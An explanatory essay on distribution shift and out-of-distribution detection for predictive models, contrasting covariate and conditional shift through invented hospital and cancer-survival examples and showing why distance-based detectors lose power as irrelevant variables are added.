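# Functionally Out-of-Distribution Inputs: Detecting Changes in How Outcomes Depend on Inputs

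## What do covariate shift, conditional shift and out-of-distribution detection mean?

A predictive model is a rule for estimating an outcome from a set of inputs. An analyst fits the rule to training data, meaning past cases for which both inputs and outcome are on record, and then applies it to new cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet. A hospital might fit one to last year's discharges and use it to estimate each new patient's chance of readmission. This works on the assumption that new cases come from the same probability distribution as the old ones. When they don't, statisticians speak of distribution shift, and accuracy can fall a long way. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, collected fifteen yes-or-no prediction tasks from fields such as finance, health and education. Well-tuned models lost between about 1 and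 34 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers moved them to groups outside the training data. (They kept only tasks with a measurable loss, so the range shows how large the damage can be and not how common it is.)

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to identify cases that come from a different distribution than the training data as they arrive, before their outcomes are known. Cases from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). Some differences matter more for prediction than others. For example, the new patients may be older but have the same risk at each age as before, or they may have the same ages but a different risk. Lu and Ishwaran (2025), in *General OOD Detection via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority*, want detectors to focus on changes in how outcomes depend on inputs. They call an input "functionally OOD" when such a change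 affects regions the model relies on.

### Two ways a distribution can change

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it always splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how common each set of input values is. P(Y|X), the conditional outcome distribution, describes how common each outcome is among cases with given input values. A supervised model estimates P(Y|X) or a summary of it, such as the mean.

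Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is another word for an input variable). Take an invented hospital whose only input is the patient's age group:

| Age group | Share of patients, training | Share of patients, new | Readmission rate, training | Readmission rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 80% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 20% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
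| All | 100% | 100% | 14% | 24% |

The overall rate rises from 14% to 24% only because the patients are older. A model that gives younger patients a 10% risk and older patients a 30% risk is still correct.

Conditional shift is a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) moves too. Here it happens with the ages held fixed:

| Age group | Share of patients, training | Share of patients, new | Readmission rate, training | Readmission rate, new |
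|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 80% | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| 60 and over | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 14% | 14% |

Now the same model is wrong for every patient. No patient has an unusual age, and the overall readmission rate is unchanged because the two errors cancel out.

Covariate shift can still lead to bad predictions. If the training data held only twenty older patients, the 30% estimate would have a standard error of about ten percentage points, and after the shift in the first table the model would use that estimate for 70% of its cases. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, describe how predictions can be bad when a region with too few training cases becomes common later. A single surprising outcome need not indicate a shift, because one in ten younger patients returns to the hospital even when the model's 10% estimate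 is exactly right.

Real cases are harder to classify than invented ones. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, which is a reasonable case of covariate shift. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for cancer survival prediction, uses differences in CT scanner settings as an example. But Hodge and colleagues also say that covariate shift can be caused by a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that assumes Fahrenheit. This example seems misclassified, because a recorded 40 used to mean a hot day and now means a cold one, so any outcome that depends on the weather has a new distribution at X = 40. A fault that changes what a recorded value means can change P(Y|X) as well as P(X).

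Clearer examples of conditional shift come from changes in the outcome's definition. González and colleagues describe a cut-off on a continuous measurement. Raising the cut-off for a positive result turns some former positives into negatives without changing P(X). The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* mentions diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which psychiatrists revise from time to time.

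Another common source of conditional shift is a variable that nobody recorded. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) say conditional shift is common in tabular data because variables are missing. Tabular data is data in rows and columns, with a named variable in each column. Suppose 60% of older smokers return to the hospital and 20% of older non-smokers do. If the share of older patients who smoke rises from a quarter to three quarters, their overall return rate rises from 30% to 50%, which is the change in the second table. If the hospital had recorded smoking, this change would have been a covariate shift. The type of shift therefore depends partly on which columns are in the table.

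The joint distribution can also be factored as P(Y) P(X|Y). In label shift, also called prior probability shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed. P(Y|X) usually changes too. If the hospital's overall readmission rate doubles from 14% to 28%, and the age mix stays the same among readmitted patients and among the rest, Bayes' rule gives readmission rates of about 21% for younger patients and about 51% for older patients. P(Y|X) stays the same if the two outcomes never share an input value, because X then determines Y. Gardner and colleagues think that nearly all real shifts are unknown mixtures of changes in inputs, labels and the relation between them.

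The terminology is inconsistent. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) complained that researchers used several names for one concept and one name for several. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls conditional shift "concept drift", while *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) treats "concept shift" and "concept drift" as synonyms; both reserve the term for cases in which P(X) stays fixed. Zeng and colleagues write "Y|X-shift", and *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) uses both "conditional distribution shift" and "concept shift". Covariate shift is also called "X-shift", and the documentation of the DataEval package adds "population shift" and "virtual drift". The worst conflict is over "conditional shift" itself, which in *Domain Adaptation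 under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) means a change in P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs given the outcome, with P(Y) fixed. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, still uses the term this way.

### Support, signal and noise

The support of a distribution is the part of the input space where its probability lies. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines it as the set of points for which every open region around the point, however small, has positive probability. If the hospital never admits children, age 12 lies outside the support of its training distribution. A combination of values can also lie outside the support even if each value is ordinary on its own, such as an adult's height with an infant's weight.

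Conditional shift is defined only within the support of the training distribution, the region where it puts probability, because the training distribution doesn't determine P(Y|X) anywhere else. For example, there is no training readmission rate for twelve-year-olds, so it makes no sense to ask whether that rate has changed. Chen and Xia prove that an average of P(Y|X) over a region outside the support can take arbitrary values. They therefore match training cases with nearby new cases and compare the outcome distributions across each matched pair. Someone using a model has no evidence about the outcome for inputs outside the support, but has outdated evidence when conditional shift occurs inside it.

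Researchers commonly test detectors by adding a fixed amount to some variables and labeling the results as anomalies. Lu and Ishwaran point out that inputs altered this way can remain within the support. For example, if a variable is uniform between 0 and 1 and the researcher adds 0.1, 90% of the altered values are still between 0 and 1, so they are legitimate values.

Inputs also differ in how much they matter for the outcome. In an earlier paper on choosing variables, Lu and Ishwaran (2024), in *Model-independent variable selection via the rule-based variable priority*, begin by fixing a target, which they write as

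ψ(X) = E(g(Y) | X),

the average of some function g of the outcome among cases with inputs X. With g(Y) = Y the target is the mean outcome. The signal variables are the smallest set of inputs on which ψ depends, and all the others are noise variables. With two inputs of which only the first is signal, E(g(Y) | X₁, X₂) = E(g(Y) | X₁): once X₁ is known, X₂ adds nothing.

A noise variable can still be correlated with the outcome. In the invented hospital, grey hair is correlated with readmission, but only because it is correlated with age. Whether a variable counts as noise also depends on the quantity being estimated. A variable that changes the spread of outcomes but not their average is noise for estimating the mean, but signal for estimating the chance of an extreme result. Lu and Ishwaran note that the variables that affect survival in the first year after a breast cancer diagnosis may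 differ from those that affect survival later.

### Outliers, scores and thresholds

An outlier is a rare point from the same distribution as the rest of the data. If the hospital treats one 103-year-old every few years, that patient is an outlier but still in-distribution. A 65-year-old from the new population in the second table is OOD because the joint distribution has changed, even though 65 is an ordinary age. Whether a case is OOD depends on which distribution it comes from, and you may not be able to tell that from the input value alone. In practice, the term is used more loosely. Hodge and colleagues use OOD detection as an umbrella term for detecting outliers, anomalies and novelties, because they consider all of them relevant to safety.

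A detector computes an OOD score s(x) from each input x. A larger score means that x is less like the training data. A very simple score is the distance from the training mean in standard deviations. If training ages average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, a patient aged 73 scores 2.3.

Lu and Ishwaran compute a score for every training case and set the threshold at the 95th percentile. With 1,000 training cases sorted from lowest to highest score, the threshold is roughly the 950th value, and the detector flags any new input that scores above it. If new in-distribution cases score like the training cases, the detector falsely flags about 5% of them. A hospital with 10,000 ordinary patients would therefore get about 500 false alarms, many of them for harmless outliers. This threshold doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of OOD cases.

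If the score measures distance to the nearest training case, training cases can score lower than new cases from the same distribution, because each training case is at distance zero from itself. Unless the analyst excludes each case from its own comparison, the threshold will be too low and false alarms will exceed 5%.

### Trees, forests and out-of-bag predictions

A regression tree predicts by sorting cases into groups. The fitting program starts with all the training cases, tries cut points on the variables, and keeps the split that most reduces the squared differences between outcomes and their group averages. It repeats this within each group until the groups are small or further splits barely reduce those differences. The final groups are called terminal nodes, and the tree predicts the outcome of a new case by averaging the training outcomes in the node where that case lands.

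Each terminal node corresponds to a list of conditions on variables, which Lu and Ishwaran call a rule, such as x₁ > 3 and x₅ < 1. The rule defines a box in the input space, open on any side where it sets no limit. If the training cases inside the box have an average outcome of 7.2, every new case that satisfies both conditions gets the prediction 7.2. That includes a case with x₁ = 3,000, even if x₁ never exceeded 5 in the training data. A tree assigns every input to a terminal node, however far the input is from the training data, and the prediction doesn't show how far away the input is.

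Single decision trees are unstable, because changing a few training cases can alter an early split and everything below it. A random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, averages the predictions of many trees, often several hundred. The algorithm grows each tree on its own random sample of the training cases and usually considers only a random selection of the variables at each split, so the trees differ and their errors partly cancel.

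In a standard random forest, each tree is grown on a sample drawn with replacement from the training cases, with as many draws as there are cases. About 37% of the cases are never drawn for a given tree, and these are "out-of-bag" for that tree. In a forest of 500 trees, a given training case is out-of-bag for about 184, and the average of those trees' predictions is its out-of-bag prediction. Comparing these predictions with the actual outcomes gives a fair estimate of how the forest would do on new cases from the same distribution, so the analyst does not have to set any data aside.

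### Outcomes that are survival times

In much of medicine, the outcome is the time T until an event such as death. The survival function S(t|x) = P(T > t | X = x) is the probability that a patient with inputs x gets past time t without the event. It starts at 1 and never increases with t, and its values at every t determine the distribution of T given X = x.

The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at time t among those still at risk. A constant hazard of 0.1 per year gives a five-year survival probability of e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Hazards usually vary with time. After major surgery, for example, the hazard is highest in the early weeks.

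Censoring means knowing only that the event had not happened by the last time a person was observed. In the esophageal cancer registry that Lu and Ishwaran analyse, patients alive at last contact are censored. Dropping them would make survival look worse than it is, so survival methods keep them and use the fact that, for example, someone last seen alive at three years has T > 3.

### Measures for detectors and for predictions

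AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD case scores higher than a randomly chosen ID case. If two OOD cases score 5 and 2 and two ID cases score 3 and 1, the OOD case has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD cases that the detector flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. With the same four scores, precision is 1 when the detector reaches the first OOD case and 2/3 when it reaches the second, which gives an average precision of about 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUC-PR equal to the share of OOD cases in the test set, which is 0.5 here but would be 0.01 if one case in a hundred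 were OOD. AUC-PR values are therefore not directly comparable between test sets with different shares of OOD cases.

The C-index, or concordance index, evaluates a survival model's predictions, not flags. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly by risk. A pair is comparable when the data show who had the event first. Suppose Ann dies after one year, Ben dies after three, and Cara is alive at last contact after two. Ann can be compared with both of the others, but Ben and Cara can't be compared because nobody knows whether Cara outlived Ben. If the model ranks Cara as the highest risk, then Ann, then Ben, it gets one of the two comparable pairs right, for a C-index of 0.5. Because the C-index depends only on order, it can stay the same after a serious conditional shift. For example, if every patient's hazard doubles, the model may rank patients as well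 as before even though every survival probability it predicts is too high.

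## When is an input functionally out-of-distribution?

The definition compares the conditional outcome distribution in the training population, P(Y|X), with the one in the population that the new input comes from, P\*(Y|X). Lu and Ishwaran regard an input as functionally OOD when P\*(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X) "over regions of the feature space that the model relies upon" (a feature is an input variable). They also use a broader term, "anomaly", for an input from a population whose joint distribution P(X,Y) differs from the training one for any reason, such as a new mix of patients or a new way of measuring.

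The functional definition is meant to avoid false alarms caused by changes in noise variables. If new patients differ from old ones only in a variable unrelated to the outcome, P(X) has changed but P(Y|X) hasn't, and the model should predict as well as before. A detector of unusual inputs may still flag these patients.

Most other definitions come from image classification, and they vary widely. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call out-of-distribution detection "notoriously ill-defined". Earlier researchers wanted to detect images of new classes, such as a car shown to an animal classifier, while some later ones want to detect whatever makes the model fail. Survival times have no classes, so the earlier definition doesn't apply to them.

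### Four patients and one model

Imagine a model that estimates a patient's chance of surviving five years after cancer surgery. A hospital fitted it to 5,000 past patients using age, tumor length, the number of lymph nodes containing cancer, and height. Height is a noise variable and the others are signal variables. For a 65-year-old with two cancerous nodes, the true five-year survival rate is 80% minus 5 percentage points per centimeter of tumor, or 60% at 4 cm. Four new patients arrive:

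- The tall patient is 215 cm, taller than anyone in the training data, and ordinary in every other way. This patient comes from a new clinic for retired basketball players, who survive as often as shorter people of the same age with the same disease.
- The long-tumor patient is 65 and has two cancerous nodes and an 11 cm tumor. Only three training patients had tumors over 10 cm. This patient comes from a region where doctors diagnose the cancer late, but survival at each tumor length is the same as in the training data.
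- The new-drug patient is 65 and has two cancerous nodes, a 4 cm tumor and an average height. Since the hospital fitted the model, it has introduced a drug that raises survival for such patients from 60% to 80%. The model has no input for treatment.
- The rare-combination patient has a 1 cm tumor and fifteen cancerous nodes. Each value is ordinary on its own, but only two training patients had both. This patient comes from the training population itself.

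Some definitions use density, which is how much probability the training distribution puts near a case. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, a distribution is OOD if its cases have almost no density under the joint training distribution of inputs and outcomes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, counts anything outside the in-distribution set as OOD, including dogs of a breed missing from the training photographs. By density, the tall patient is OOD, and so are the long-tumor and rare-combination patients if the cut-off is loose enough. The new-drug patient is not, because the training data contain plenty of 65-year-olds with 4 cm tumors who lived five years.

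Other definitions, including the usual one, classify an input by the distribution it came from. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses the usual definition, with the choice of reference distribution depending on the application. By this definition, the rare-combination patient is in-distribution and the other three are OOD. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) has a category of OOD inputs for which P(X) has changed but P(Y|X) has not, which is nearly the reverse of the functional definition.

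| Patient | Low density in training | Different joint distribution | Covariate shift only | Functionally OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long tumor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New drug | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rare combination | Yes | No | No | No |

The only functionally OOD patient is the one whose inputs look completely normal.

Whether a detector should ignore some differences between inputs depends on the definition of out-of-distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance score based on its internal features could detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs. Li and colleagues consider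 this a basic flaw in detectors built on classifiers, whereas Lu and Ishwaran want a detector to ignore whatever has no bearing on the outcome. These positions are compatible because a dog has no correct label among airplane, cat and truck, while a tall patient still has a survival time that the model can estimate.

### One patient, many populations

P\*(Y|X) is a property of a population, so one patient's inputs can't show whether it has changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames out-of-distribution detection as a hypothesis test on one sample, which decides whether an input x came from the training distribution P or from some other distribution Q. The test statistic depends only on x, so a 65-year-old with a 4 cm tumor and two cancerous nodes gets the same value before and after the hospital adopts the drug, and no threshold can separate the two cases.

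So calling this patient functionally OOD is shorthand for a claim about a population. Suppose half of the patients like this one get the drug. Five-year survival is then 80% among those who get it, 60% among those who don't, and 70% overall. The model's estimate of 60% is 20 points too low for the treated patients, correct for the untreated ones, and 10 points too low for the whole group. The definition doesn't specify which group to use, so the user has to choose. The sensible choice is probably the group whose treatment the predictions will guide.

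Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found the same problem with images. As they brightened test photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%, and they saw no obvious step at which the photographs became OOD. The least ambiguous definition they could find was that a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold chosen by the user. They point out that this makes OOD status "a property of a set" and not of single images. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, also criticize the standard definition of OOD as a difference in distribution. They would divide OOD data into four kinds, because progress on one may not extend to the others.

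Another problem with the functional definition is that its "≠" covers differences of any size. Survival rates in two real hospitals are never exactly equal for every kind of patient, so the definition, read literally, would cover almost any new population. A usable version needs a measure of how far apart the two conditional distributions are.

### Inputs outside the training support

Suppose the late-diagnosis region also sends a patient with a 16 cm tumor, which is outside the training support. As with the twelve-year-olds whom the first hospital never admitted, there is then no training P(Y|X) to compare with. Chen and Xia (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) prove this as follows. Call the training distribution of inputs P and the new one P′. If the support of P′ contains a point outside the support of P, some open region U around that point has P(U) = 0 and P′(U) > 0.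 Probability theory defines the conditional probability of an event A only through averages: for every region B, averaging P(A|X = x) over B with the weights of P must give the probability that A happens and X lies in B. We can therefore set P(A|X = x) to any constant c between 0 and 1 throughout U without changing any of these averages, because U has weight zero under P. But the average under P′ changes with c. If 10% of new patients fall in U, the average survival that the training distribution implies for new patients can vary by 10 percentage points, and every value in that range is equally valid.

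This problem also affects the example of the tall patient. The training data contain no outcomes for people who are 215 cm tall, so calling height a noise variable at that value assumes that a pattern seen at ordinary heights continues. The invented example stipulates that it does, but in a real hospital it might not, since extreme height can be a sign of a hormonal disorder that shortens life. Lu and Ishwaran's argument that noise shifts are harmless holds within the support of the training data but needs this extra assumption outside it.

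In an earlier version of their work, Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define a "point" shift, the distance between the two outcome distributions at the same x, and restrict it to inputs in both supports. For other inputs they use matched pairs of nearby points and compute

S = E[ W₁( P(Y|X = x), P\*(Y|X = x′) ) ],

where the average runs over matched pairs of a training input x and a new input x′. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no outcome it is just the difference between the two probabilities. So S is the average gap in outcomes between matched patients.

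The matching comes from optimal transport, a method for pairing two distributions at the lowest total cost. Chen and Xia choose the matching γ that minimizes

E[ distance(x, x′) ] + β H(γ),

where H(γ) measures how far γ is from pairing inputs at random. When β is above zero, there is exactly one best matching. Every pair joins a point in the training support to a point in the new support, so S never calls for an outcome distribution that doesn't exist.

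With this repair, S no longer isolates conditional shift. Take 65-year-olds with two cancerous nodes. In training, half have 4 cm tumors and half have 8 cm tumors; in the new population, half have 4 cm tumors and half have 12 cm tumors. With β = 0, the closest matching pairs 4 with 4 and 8 with 12. Survival is 60% for both groups in the first pair, but 40% and 20% in the second, so S is 10 percentage points even though survival follows the same rule in both populations, 80% minus 5 points per centimeter. With β above zero, S can be positive even when the two populations are identical, because the matching pairs some 4 cm tumors with 8 cm ones. Chen and Xia prove that the matching is unique for β > 0. They also prove that S agrees with the older measure of conditional shift only when β = 0, P(X) is the same in both populations, and the inputs fully determine the outcomes. They recommend a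 small positive β as a compromise.

This matters little for their main result, an upper limit on a model's error in the new population. The limit is the model's error in the training population plus multiples of the covariate shift and S, and it still holds if S is larger than the true conditional shift. It matters more when S is used to explain why a model failed. Chen and Xia analyzed a public contest to predict how mutations affect the heat stability of enzymes, with 60 enzyme families for training and 120 others as new populations. They concluded that contestants' models failed to generalize because of a large conditional shift between families. Part of that S could come from matched enzymes with different inputs under one shared rule, so this conclusion is less well supported than the error limit. Estimating S also requires outcomes from the new population, which a hospital doesn't have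 on the day its patients arrive.

### What "regions the model relies on" could mean

The phrase could refer to parts of the input space, such as tumors under 6 cm, or to a subset of the variables. Lu and Ishwaran write about regions, but they also want detectors to focus on the variables most relevant to prediction, and the two readings can lead to opposite answers.

Suppose the hospital introduces a different drug at a fixed dose. It raises survival from 60% to 80% in patients over 170 cm and lowers it to 40% in shorter patients, for whom the dose is too strong. Suppose also that half of the patients at every age, tumor length and node count are over 170 cm. Survival given the signal variables alone is still 60%, so a comparison using only those variables finds no shift. It misses the effect of height, which was noise before the new drug. Given all four variables, survival has changed for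 every patient, and the model's prediction of 60% is always wrong by 20 percentage points. If the definition is meant to catch threats to prediction, the comparison has to include variables that the model ignores.

The phrase is also unclear if it refers to parts of the input space. Three patients in the training data had tumors over 10 cm, and the model will give a prediction for any new patient in that range. Whether the model "relies on" that region could depend on how many training patients are in it or on how many future patients will be. Lu and Ishwaran don't say which.

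### Extreme values of signal variables

The long-tumor patient has a 25% chance of surviving five years, as the training population's rule implies. This is pure covariate shift, so the patient isn't functionally OOD under the definition as written. But the prediction may still be bad, because the training data include few long tumors. If the model is a random forest whose terminal nodes group this patient with others whose tumors average 8 cm, it will predict about 40%, which is 15 points too high.

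Lu and Ishwaran clearly want to catch patients like this one. In one of their simulations, every input lies between 0 and 1, and a formula generates the outcome from five of them. They shift the most influential inputs without changing the formula, and label a case anomalous only if some value lands outside that range. Their detector, outPro, measures how far an input is from comparable training cases in the signal variables. Both the simulation and the detector therefore address whether an input falls outside the support of the training data, not whether P(Y|X) has changed, as the definition requires.

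The argument about noise variables has the same weakness. A shift confined to height leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, but a shift confined to tumor length can too, and in that case neither patient is functionally out-of-distribution under the definition. The two shifts differ because a shortage of training data along a signal variable like tumor length can make a prediction inaccurate, while a shortage along a noise variable like height usually doesn't.

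### Defining the problem by its errors

Guérin and colleagues propose dropping distributions and asking directly whether the model is wrong. They write f(x) for the model's answer and Ω(x) for the correct one, and define the model's scope as

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

Any input outside D_f is "out-of-model-scope", and a perfect monitor rejects exactly those inputs. D_f depends on the model, so retraining can move an input in or out of scope. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* offers a related alternative, defining OOD samples as those to which the model cannot or is not meant to generalize.

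To see how much the two goals differ, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector using the known origin of each test image. They ran it with two network designs on 27 image collections containing new classes, altered images or adversarial attacks (small changes designed to fool a classifier). With new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the tests. It missed a larger share of errors with altered images and attacks, and there it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

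These recall figures depend heavily on how common OOD images are. If the network with 93.7% accuracy on ordinary images is wrong on every image of a new class, a perfect OOD detector catches about 94% of its errors when the two kinds of image are equally common. When only one image in a hundred is from a new class, the detector catches about 14%, because most errors are then on ordinary images.

The error-based definition works well for the long-tumor patient, but it assumes that each input has one correct answer. Guérin and colleagues say it would extend easily from classification to other tasks. I expect this to be harder for uncertain outcomes. A patient with a predicted 60% chance of living five years either lives that long or doesn't, and neither result shows that 60% was wrong. One could instead call a prediction wrong when it differs from the true survival rate at x by more than, say,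 5 points. But that rate depends on the population, so the user again has to choose a population.

### Three separate properties

A new input has weak support in the signal variables if few or no training cases resemble it in those variables. Conditional shift is present if P(Y|X) has changed in the population the input comes from. The prediction is wrong if it differs from the true value for that population by more than the user can tolerate.

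| Patient | Weak support in signal variables | Conditional shift | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | No | No | No |
| Long tumor | Yes | No | Yes |
| New drug | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rare combination | Yes | No | Possibly not |

The last entry depends on whether tumor length still affects survival once fifteen nodes contain cancer. If it doesn't, a forest that groups this patient with long-tumor patients who also have fifteen cancerous nodes will still predict the right survival rate.

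Conditional shift doesn't guarantee a wrong prediction either. A drug that prolongs life only from the sixth year onward changes the distribution of survival times but not the five-year survival rate. A prediction can also be wrong without any shift. For example, one of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images in its own training set.

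## Why can distance in the full input space mislead?

Many detectors score an input by its distance from the training data, counting every variable whether or not it affects the outcome. Lu and Ishwaran argue that ordinary variation in many irrelevant variables can hide a shift in a few relevant ones, and that a large shift in one irrelevant variable can make a detector flag an input even when the prediction is still good.

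### Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance

Before measuring distance, analysts usually standardize each variable by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. Otherwise a height in millimeters would count for more than the same height in meters. The Euclidean distance of a standardized input (z₁, …, z_d) from the training mean is

√(z₁² + … + z_d²),

where d is the number of variables.

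Euclidean distance ignores correlations. Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.8. A patient two standard deviations above average on both is fairly ordinary, while one who is two above on height and two below on weight is very rare, but both have a Euclidean distance of 2.8. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here μ is the vector of training means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair. The tall, heavy patient now has a distance of 2.1, and the tall, light one has a distance of 6.3. If the variables are uncorrelated, Mahalanobis distance equals Euclidean distance on the standardized variables.

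### How noise variables hide a shift

If d inputs are independent and each has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the squared distance from the mean is a sum of d squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The squared distance therefore has mean d and variance 2d, and it follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom.

Shifting one signal variable by 3 changes its square from Z² to (Z + 3)² = Z² + 6Z + 9, which averages 10 instead of 1. The mean squared distance therefore rises by 9 regardless of the number of variables, d, while the standard deviation of the squared distance for unshifted inputs, √(2d), grows with d.

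The squared distance of a shifted case has a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which depends on d and on the sum of the squared shifts, λ = 9. If 5% of ordinary cases exceed a threshold c, the chance of flagging a shifted case is

Σⱼ e^(−λ/2) (λ/2)ʲ / j! × P(χ²_(d+2j) > c), summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

This gives:

| Variables | Threshold c | Ordinary cases, mean (SD) | Shifted cases, mean | Shifted cases flagged |
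|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 1 (1.4) | 10 | 85% |
| 5 | 11.1 | 5 (3.2) | 14 | 62% |
| 100 | 124.3 | 100 (14.1) | 109 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1,074.7 | 1,000 (44.7) | 1,009 | 7.5% |

The first row shows a test on the relevant variable alone. With 999 irrelevant variables added, the detector flags shifted cases barely more often than ordinary ones. For the detector to catch a shift 80% of the time, the relevant variable would have to move by 2.8 standard deviations if tested alone, but by nearly 11 if tested together with the other 999.

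Part of this loss comes from adding the variables together, and the rest comes from not knowing which variable to watch. A detector that used only each case's most extreme value would avoid the adding. With the threshold again set for 5% false alarms, it would flag 68% of shifted cases with 5 variables, 35% with 100 and 19% with 1,000.

Distance to the nearest training cases has a similar problem. The squared distance between two ordinary cases has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d), so the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is √(2/d). This ratio is 63% with 5 variables but only 4.5% with 1,000. With 1,000 variables, the nearest cases are hardly nearer than the rest. The *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) lists this concentration of scores and noise variables as known difficulties with high-dimensional data.

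Tests on real tables also show missed shifts, though usually less dramatic ones. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, used two databases of intensive-care patients, eICU and MIMIC-IV. They summarized each repeated measurement with six statistics over seven time windows, giving 42 columns per measurement, and multiplied one column at a time by 10, 100 or 1,000. Local outlier factor, a detector that compares the density around a case with that around its neighbors, had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.78 on the two databases at a factor of 10. At a factor of 1,000 these rose only to 0.91 and 0.87. Noise variables may not explain all the misses, because any zeros in a column stay the same when multiplied.

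ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detectors, tests the effect of noise variables more directly by adding irrelevant columns to existing tables. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) cites ADBench's finding that detectors can lose up to about 10% in AUROC when the number of columns grows by half. A modest loss is roughly consistent with the calculation above, since multiplying d by 1.5 increases the spread of the squared distance by only 22%.

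In the August 2026 version of their paper, Lu and Ishwaran compared five scoring rules on 61 regression datasets. Nearest-neighbor distance on all variables had an average rank of 4.19, against 2.33 for nearest-neighbor distance on selected, weighted variables. The comparison favors selection because Lu and Ishwaran created the anomalies by altering only the most predictive variables. It also doesn't separate the effect of selecting variables from that of weighting them.

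### False alarms from noise variables

Suppose a model has five inputs, one of which is a blood marker unrelated to the outcome. The hospital switches to a new laboratory, whose readings of this marker are ten standard deviations higher. If the model ignores the marker, its predictions don't change. But the squared distance now averages 105, against a threshold of 11.1, so the detector flags nearly every patient. A distance computed from only the four inputs that predict the outcome would still flag 5% of patients.

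Raising the threshold wouldn't help. Patients with a three-standard-deviation shift in a signal variable have an average squared distance of only 14, so a threshold high enough to prevent alarms from the harmless shift would miss nearly all of these patients. Adding variables would make the harmless shift harder to detect too, but that shift is so large that a detector with 1,000 variables would still flag about 69% of the patients who have it.

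In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured both errors on 14 distribution shifts. They used TabPFN and TabICL, pretrained networks that make predictions for a new table without further training. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points and as benign otherwise. The detectors judged batches of 128 cases, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms on unshifted data.

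Mahalanobis distance flagged at least 88% of batches in six of the seven benign shifts and missed between 45% and 82% of batches in four of the seven harmful ones. Nearest-neighbor distance flagged at least 95% of batches in six of the harmful shifts, but also at least 77% in six of the benign ones. Its high detection rate is therefore little evidence that it can distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones.

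These results don't isolate the effect of noise variables, because the distance scores use a network's internal representation of each case, not the original columns, and the benign shifts weren't confined to noise variables. In one of these shifts, which used census income data, accuracy rose by 9.4 points. Nguyen and colleagues explain that under covariate shift, accuracy changes only if the share of cases in the region where the model makes mistakes changes, while their detector responds to movement anywhere. The same reasoning applies to distance scores. If new patients have easier cases than earlier patients, a detector may flag them because of their signal variables, so removing the noise variables would prevent only some false alarms.

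### Why density estimates share the difficulty

A detector can also flag cases where the estimated density of the training distribution is low. For d independent standard normal inputs, the logarithm of the density is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log(2π) − (x₁² + … + x_d²)/2.

Only the squared distance varies from case to case, so density ranks cases exactly as distance does. The detection rates in the table above therefore also apply to density, even when the detector uses the true density rather than an estimate.

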